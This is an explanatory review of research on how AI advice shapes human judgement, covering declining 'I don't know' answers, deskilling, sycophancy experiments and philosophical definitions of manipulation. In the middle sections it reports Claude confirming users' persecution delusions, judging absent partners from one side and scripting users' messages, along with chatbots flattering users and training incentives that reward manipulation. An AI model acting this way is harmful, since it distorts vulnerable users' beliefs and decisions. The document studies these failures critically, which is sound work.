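### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on whether access to AI changes their willingness to decline a question when they can't check the answer. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and picked a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong. Stronger models often answered most of them correctly.

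In the first experiment, people without AI said they didn't know, or left a blank, on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved copies of its wrong answers. The figures were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fourth experiment, participants saw a reminder of these stakes with every question. In the fifth, they also saw the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the share of questions people declined to answer.

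| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: AI on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth: AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth: AI answer always shown, with reminders of the stakes | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues found no sign that having AI available made money less effective at getting people to admit ignorance, although they had predicted it would. Money made people slightly more willing to decline to answer, with or without AI, though the increase wasn't always statistically significant. It also led them to ask for the AI's advice less often and, when AI was available, to get more answers right. But people with AI still declined far less often than people without it. Unrequested advice had about the same effect as requested advice, which matters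 because search engines and writing assistants now offer AI answers without being asked.

When nothing was at stake, people with AI got 9% of the questions right across these experiments, compared with 28% for people without it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or could have reached. Their confidence, measured only in the third experiment, averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. Judging by the rates of right, wrong and missing answers in the fifth experiment, participants playing for money lost about 39 cents over the six questions if they saw the AI's answers, and about 4 cents if they didn't.

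Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half. People with AI and money at stake were on average 74% confident, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was to assume that a chatbot that can answer so many questions about films would get the colour of a turtle right, and its fluent reply gave no sign that it might be wrong. The experiments also don't show whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, which would make the change much less harmful.

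AI advice doesn't always raise confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment in which 440 people assessed their own judgements when a computer recommendation disagreed with them. People were less confident when the advice supposedly came from AI, especially if they rejected it. This may be because they had a view for the AI to contradict, while many of those answering the film questions had none. If so, even someone who correctly rejects a chatbot's advice may end up less sure of a good decision.

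### Preferring human advice but following the AI

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether disliking AI protects people from relying on it too much. Antipov (2026) describes their three investment experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people, in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, written for a Russian news site. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied the options and made a provisional investment with real money at stake. After that, each received a recommendation from a human or AI adviser, chosen at random, and could change the amount. The difference between the first and final amounts measured the adviser's influence.

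AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did, even though they said they preferred human advisers. In the experiment that measured trust, people who trusted AI less wanted a human adviser more, but they were no less influenced by the AI. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

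The two kinds of adviser could have equal influence without either having much. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. Someone who planned to invest £40 and was advised to invest £100 would then invest about £60. If participants responded this way to both kinds of adviser, they still relied mainly on their own judgement. The experiments didn't test whether the advice was good, so they don't show whether following it was a mistake.

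*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports an even wider gap between what people prefer and what they follow. In its three experiments, with 1,176 people and real payments, participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, but most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a savings bank, found that a human presence made AI advice more attractive, largely by making it more emotionally appealing.

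In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used an investment choice that did have a right answer. One of two providers was always cheaper overall, but this wasn't immediately obvious, according to a University of Bayreuth press release (2026). A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. On these figures, a chatbot would have to recommend the better fund about 60% of the time to help on average, a much higher share than in the first puzzle experiment. Human advisers, who had a financial incentive, influenced people less than the chatbot did. People followed the chatbot just as much when they learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

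### Believing that an AI can predict one's choices

An AI system may affect a decision without giving any advice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, to study this in 1,305 people. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant may take both boxes or only Box B. Before choosing, she learns that an AI has already predicted her choice and that Box B contains $3 only if the AI predicted she would take Box B alone.

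Nothing she does now can change what is in Box B, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. But if she thinks the AI can predict her choice, she may treat that choice as a clue to what it predicted, and leave Box A, hoping that Box B is full. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational when the predictor is very accurate. In these experiments, the "AI" made no real predictions.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second study, with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% with a random process. In the AI groups, giving up the dollar lowered average earnings by 11% if Box B was always full and by 43% if it was always empty, compared with everyone taking both boxes.

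Confidence in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain why people left Box A. In the second study, people told of an AI prediction estimated on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that rate, even someone who treats her choice as a clue to the prediction should take both boxes, because Box B alone would be worth an average of 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and both boxes would be worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. On this reasoning, leaving Box A makes sense only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who left it also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both boxes. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people also feel a pull to act as they expect themselves to. Ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain the choice, since people who knew more about AI were more likely to leave Box A.

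The third study used written scenarios about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. People gave up the guaranteed benefit in 11% of cases without a prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's, so the AI's prediction had no more influence here than the expert's. In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, fewer people left Box A behind as the rounds went on, but 31% still did in the last round.

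Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in AI predictions can narrow the futures people consider. But they recorded which boxes people took, so they had only indirect evidence of which possibilities people thought about. The result is clearer as a warning about tools that forecast users' behaviour. A student who reads an AI's prediction that she will drop out of a course may start to plan around it, even if it is no better than a guess.

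### Loss of skill

These experiments measured judgement while AI was available, so they couldn't have detected a lasting loss of skill. The best-known evidence on such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

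That would be a serious decline, but the study was observational. It had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. It also ended too soon to show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of cause, from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than a control group without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use it for. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of full answers, did even better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. However, the students who did worse were learning something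 new, so their results don't show that using AI erodes skills people already have, as it may have done for the endoscopists.

A loss of skill can also make AI look more useful than it is. If a doctor finds fewer growths on her own than she used to, the gap between her results with and without AI widens, even if her results with AI haven't improved. A hospital that looked only at this gap would conclude that the AI was helping more each year.

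### Following an adviser who is usually right

Much of the behaviour in these experiments is reasonable if the AI is usually right, and Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational. Current models solve puzzles like theirs far more than 36% of the time, so Raz and Zagzebski's argument for deferring to a reliable authority applies.

But the break-even calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose that acting on a chatbot's advice gains £10 when it is right and loses £90 when it is wrong. Following it blindly then makes money on average only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A good record on puzzles is also a poor guide to accuracy about turtles in films. People in both sets of experiments were about as confident with a wrong chatbot as would have been justified with a good one, so they would have had little reason to seek a second opinion.

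The calculation is hardest to apply to questions of value, which may have no independent answer. A woman deciding whether to give £500 to a local hospice or to a charity abroad could count a chatbot's advice as right if it matches what she would choose after careful thought. But to find that out, she has to do the thinking she hoped to avoid. If she follows the advice first, she may come to care more about the cause it recommended, and the advice will then seem right whatever it was. Saying "I don't know" to a film question avoids a mistake, but for her, staying undecided for a week may be how she discovers what she cares about.

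The investment experiments fall between puzzles and questions of value, because how much to invest depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to take. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) studied a clearer question of value. Participants decided how to donate money after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and more often stated and justified an opinion. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

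This result is a counterexample to the idea that people adopt whatever a chatbot recommends. People may hold their own views more firmly when giving away money than when solving a puzzle. But the average could also hide increases and decreases that offset each other, and a chatbot that agreed with what each person was already inclined to do would leave donations much the same.

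## Loss of agency in real chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for signs that the chatbot might be weakening someone's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. People chose what to discuss in these conversations, whereas the experiments described above used questions picked by researchers, mostly about puzzles, films and money.

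### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

AI models did nearly all the reading, to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where disempowerment is hardly an issue, such as requests for help with code. It also discarded those where the user had malicious aims, because the researchers think a chatbot shouldn't empower people to do harm. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from none to severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential, one for each part of the definition of situational disempowerment. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

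| Potential for | Mild example | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs ("reality distortion") | The chatbot lets a mistaken statistic pass | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion on a moral question | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
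| Distorted actions | The user asks whether to send a message now | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The mild level includes a lot of ordinary behavior, such as asking a chatbot whether to send a message now. Someone who does this has hardly lost any control, so the moderate and severe levels matter most.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Each conversation got seven labels (for the three kinds of potential and four other factors described below), making 350 in total. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. That is decent agreement on a subjective question, but a one-level difference matters a lot here because moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe.

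Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect classifier. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of the total and 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly gave this label to 1 in 100 harmless conversations, its mistakes alone could account for nearly the whole figure. A check on 50 conversations, chosen to include plenty of severe ones, can't rule that out. In a separate test, the screening step erred in the other direction by discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one label. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates.

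### How common the problem is

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The share was under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

These events are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative number, Claude's rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. This calculation counts conversations, not people, and one person with a delusion might have dozens of them. It also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and that people use them for the same things. A chatbot that people use less for coding could have a higher rate, and a less agreeable one could have a lower rate. The researchers have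 published their instructions to the classifier, so other companies could run the same count on their own data.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any, so Opus also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It found signs of "actualised" reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about one for every ten with moderate or severe potential for it. For action distortion, the figure was 0.018%, or about one for every fifty. It found no actualised distortion of value judgements.

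Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. This is plausible, since the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next or into the rest of their lives. However, they had only a handful of confirmed examples on which to test this part of the classifier, so some of what it found may not have been harm.

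### Persecution stories, verdicts and scripts

Opus also summarised what happened in the conversations, and the researchers grouped similar summaries together. (The quotations in these summaries are illustrative and not users' exact words.)

In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, they offered technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely or inconsistently questioned their stories or suggested professional help, and the stories became more elaborate with each confirmation. In another group, Claude gave similar encouragement to people who said they were prophets or gods.

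Most cases were less dramatic. In the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common subject was what another person thinks or feels. The instructions to Opus give the example of a chatbot predicting that a man "will break within 7–10 days". Claude seldom made up facts. It far more often agreed with what the user already suspected or made precise claims about something nobody could know.

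Users who wanted a moral judgement tended to ask questions like "am I wrong?", and Claude would judge people after hearing only the user's side. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Under the rating rules, this counted as distorting a user's values only if Claude supplied its own verdict, rather than merely agreeing with the user's low opinion of someone.

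Conversations with the potential to distort users' actions were the largest group, at about 13,000. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote a complete script for the user. Some users asked for every message in a courtship. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending, and the users answered "perfect" and returned for the next message. A few later wrote that they had immediately regretted a message, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most people who acted on false beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, continued to hold those beliefs.

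In all three kinds of conversation, users generally asked for the responses they got. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their agency, and says Claude obliged instead of redirecting them. Whether that makes the loss more acceptable depends on what they handed over. The nurse who let a chatbot plan her household could still ask herself whether she wanted to live that way. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, and takes the answer as final, has delegated that kind of judgment about his own life.

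### Who is most at risk

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but could make it more likely:

- Vulnerability, severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. The user is in a crisis such as bereavement, abuse or suicidal distress.
- Attachment, severe in about 1 in 1,200. The user treats the chatbot as a romantic partner or a close friend, or would be lost without it.
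- Reliance and dependency, severe in about 1 in 2,500. The user may even ask the chatbot whether to shower or eat first.
- Authority projection, severe in about 1 in 3,900. The user treats the chatbot as a superior, in some cases addressing it as "Master".

When a factor was more severe, conversations more often showed disempowerment potential and more often seemed to involve actual disempowerment. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to actual disempowerment.

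Part of this connection comes from the method, because the same model rated both the factors and the potential from the same transcript, using overlapping criteria. A remark like "I trust your judgment more than mine" is evidence of both authority projection and severe potential for distorted value judgements. The authority projection label was also unreliable because it included some conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master", which is close to the opposite. The finding about vulnerability is easier to accept, because a bereavement is a fact about the user's life, not about how they talk to the chatbot.

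Users who depended on the chatbot often had few other people to turn to. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed or the user had rejected them. In most of the rest, the user had some support, but the chatbot filled gaps in it.

These patterns may be growing more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for loss of agency rose over the period, most sharply from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Users talked more about high-risk topics such as mental health and relationships, but the share also rose within those topics.

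The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The mix of conversations that users give feedback on may also have changed. If fewer users complain about broken code as models improve, emotional conversations make up a larger share of the feedback, even if people use chatbots the same way as before. The figures end in late 2025, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

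### What sycophantic advice does to people

A transcript can't show what a user would have believed without the chatbot. Experiments on sycophantic advice come closest to showing this, since agreement was the most common way in which Claude could have distorted beliefs. The best-known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged against the writer every time, but eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

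The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed these ratings compared with the critical ones.

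| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects did not change with the tone or the label. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This may be partly because endorsing replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. People often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

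These effects are large for one conversation, but they are differences between praise and criticism, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. When people discussed their own conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have had good reason.

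Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using a second model to remove approving language from its replies. In one study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounted for some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

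In a three-week study, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or held 12 conversations about personal matters with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people. If the difference in satisfaction grew, people would be turning away from friends who might have told them they were wrong, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it would.

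Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out mathematically what happens when such a person learns from examples that a chatbot has chosen to fit their hypothesis. Suppose a woman thinks her sister is equally likely to be annoyed with her or just busy. She asks a chatbot to go through her sister's messages, and it picks out three curt ones. If an annoyed sister is twice as likely as a busy one to send a curt message, and the woman takes the three as a fair sample, her odds that her sister is annoyed rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89%. But the chatbot could have found three curt messages either way, so she has become more certain without learning anything about whether her sister is annoyed.

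She wrongly assumed the sample was fair. If she knew that chatbots look for evidence on the user's side, she could discount it, and an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that many people do. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then either talked to a chatbot or didn't. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than those who decided without one. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected these people to move further apart.

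A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it still didn't push them apart compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think users extract the useful information and allow for the usual amount of flattery. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did, which supports this explanation.

This is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice always hardens people's views. It doesn't carry over easily to quarrels, because a chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but in a quarrel between brothers it has only what one of them has typed. The fact that people's views moved closer together also doesn't show that they still relied on their own judgement, because the same thing would happen if they all adopted the chatbot's view.

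### Why users' approval can reward it

About 80% of users' ratings of Claude were positive. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated above average, for all three kinds and across topics. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have sent something Claude had written and regretted it, but stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

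Favorable ratings of disempowering conversations are a problem for any developer who trains a chatbot on user approval. A user may give a drafted message a thumbs-up, send it, and lose a friend over it the next day, after the rating has already been recorded. Asking for a rating a week later would catch that regret, but it wouldn't help with a user who still believes in a false conspiracy and is grateful to the chatbot for "uncovering" it. However, the ratings don't prove that people liked the disempowering part, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

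In experiments that compare replies directly, people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, though not on every measure. Participants in the studies by Cheng and colleagues trusted the endorsing chatbot more than the critical one and were 13% more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

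*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) studied how people respond to an AI that is willing to disagree with them. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and a default with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. It changed their opinions no more or less often than the others did, but it was more likely than the default to leave them less confident.

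The strongly sycophantic version got no better ratings than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. Ordinary chatbots already agree with people a great deal, so these results are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral chatbot was less approving than an ordinary one. Together, the studies suggest that developers have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic, but may lose some of their users' approval by making them less so.

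Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters when developers train a chatbot. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers assembled 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, took 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model select the best reply from increasingly large sets. A preference for or against disempowering replies would have made their share of the selections rise or fall as the sets grew, but the share hardly changed. The preference model therefore didn't add to the problem, as raw clicks might, but it did little to correct it.

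The difference between a reply graded as disempowering and one that wasn't could be small. In one example, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, feels tired and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In the first reply, the chatbot tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. In the second, it also recommends eating, but says that the user knows their own body and work better, and asks what sounds more doable. The AI model that graded the replies counted only the first as disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher, at 0.838 against −0.139. Many people in the user's situation would also prefer the first reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently only because of phrases that defer to the user. A chatbot trained to satisfy such a grader might simply learn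 to add "you know best" to its instructions.

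## What separates manipulation from persuasion

When a chatbot assures a man that he was right to shout at his brother, it may change what he believes and whether he apologises, even if nobody at the company that built it wanted that. Whether this counts as manipulation affects who is to blame and what developers should test for. Philosophers have argued about the meaning of the word since the late 1970s, mostly with human manipulators in mind, and their definitions give conflicting answers when the influence comes from software. Five cases show where they differ:

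- A housing company's chatbot, which says openly that it is arguing for a new block of flats, gives a resident 40 true facts in its favour in ten minutes.
- The same chatbot mixes in a few false claims, such as an invented fall in rents near similar flats.
- A chatbot tells the man he was right to shout at his brother. Nobody told it to flatter him, but its training rewarded replies that users liked.
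- A writing assistant finishes people's sentences about working from home, and most of its suggestions are favourable.
- A budgeting chatbot always lists "move £50 to savings" first, because people tend to pick the first option. The user doesn't know this, but she wants to save more and would approve.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Susser and his co-authors mean intentional influence, and they count it as manipulation only if it stays hidden.

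This definition explains well why manipulation threatens agency, since people can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed. It covers the savings nudge, and it would cover the autocomplete if someone had chosen its slant. It doesn't cover the chatbot that floods people with true facts, because its aim isn't hidden.

However, some manipulation is done openly, as Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation*. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, from Moti Gorin, an employee who wants a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic and, without hiding what he is doing, keeps offering her alcohol until she relapses.

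Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, would classify such cases differently. They argue that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if she doesn't. Neither label fits Janice's case. Her father has hardly persuaded her, since he has given her no new reason to think New York is dangerous, and it is hardly coercion when she could still get on the plane.

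### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) treats hidden influence as one version of a broader idea, that manipulation bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means leaving it out altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, almost nothing counts as manipulation, because even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about. Counting any influence that isn't strictly rational would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview.

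Some philosophers define manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally exploit a person's capacity to respond to reasons so that she responds to them badly. But what counts as responding badly depends on the standard used. For example, a resident who backs new flats because they will raise the value of her house may be reasoning well about her finances but badly about what she owes her neighbours.

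On the trickery view, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by feeding his jealousy. Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Robert Noggle's earlier definition, the subject of Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), uses the manipulator's own standard, while other philosophers prefer an objective one. The choice matters for chatbots because a chatbot that invents a statistic may have no standard of its own by which the statistic is false.

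Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which work by making it unpleasant to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. A companion app that told a user it would be lonely if she logged off would apply the same kind of pressure. Most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms.

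Noggle (2025) has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake in trickery is the faulty state of mind, while in pressure it is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a parent who thinks a child is too young for a phone buys one to stop the nagging. Shlomo Cohen questions whether pressure works like this, since the parent may have sensibly decided that buying the phone was worth it for some peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, not just as having made a mistake.

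Cohen thinks that no list of conditions can define manipulation. He considers it a matter of degree, depending on features such as how much an influence exploits someone's vulnerabilities, how transparent it is and whether its effects are unwanted. He also denies that it is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. This may well be how people ordinarily use the word, but a developer who wants to test a chatbot for manipulation still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

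### Definitions made for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues describe four features from which researchers could build a definition:

- Incentive: changing someone's beliefs or behaviour raises the reward a system gets in training.
- Intent: the system influences people in a systematic way, as if it were planning for the effect on some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her.
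- Harm: she is worse off than she would have been without the influence.

Researchers can look for an incentive to influence a person by diagramming what affects what during training and checking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. Suppose a video site's recommendations gradually change what a user likes, and her tastes affect how long she watches. If the site rewards its system only for today's viewing, *r*₁, changing her tastes for tomorrow doesn't increase the reward. If it rewards the total over a month, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₃₀, the system has an incentive to change her tastes so that she watches more, because this can increase the total.

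Harm is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For the video site, the comparison could be with random recommendations, a competitor's recommendations or no site at all. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this would make a program that teaches mathematics manipulative, because its purpose is to change what its students believe.

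*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) starts instead from the methods a system uses. It treats persuasion as a broad category that includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making.

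They also separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. The process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines someone's ability to decide for themselves, even if they end up better off. Rational persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, a parent may follow sound advice about a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

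Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this approach into a test. They count how often a chatbot's replies contain any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A reply with such a cue counts even if it changes no one's mind, whereas the hidden-influence view requires the influence to succeed. Their definition also differs from the earlier one by requiring that manipulation *deliberately* circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason. This brings back the question of intent, which matters for flattery.

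### The five cases compared

The table applies five of the definitions to the cases. It omits the pressure account, which covers none of the cases as described. Most versions of the reasoning and trickery accounts also require intent, but the table leaves out that requirement for both so that their other differences are visible.

| Case | Hidden influence | Damage to reasoning | Trickery | All four features (incentive, intent, covertness, harm) | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
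|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | No, the aim is open | Only if she can't weigh them | Only if the selection misleads her | No, too little is hidden | Only if the pace or selection misleads her |
| False facts mixed in | Yes, if planned | Yes | Yes | Yes, if systematic and harmful | Yes |
| Unintended flattery | No, nobody intended it | Probably | Yes, if he was in the wrong | Yes, if systematic and harmful | Probably |
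| Slanted autocomplete | Only if someone chose the slant | Probably | Unclear | Unclear, there may be no incentive | Probably |
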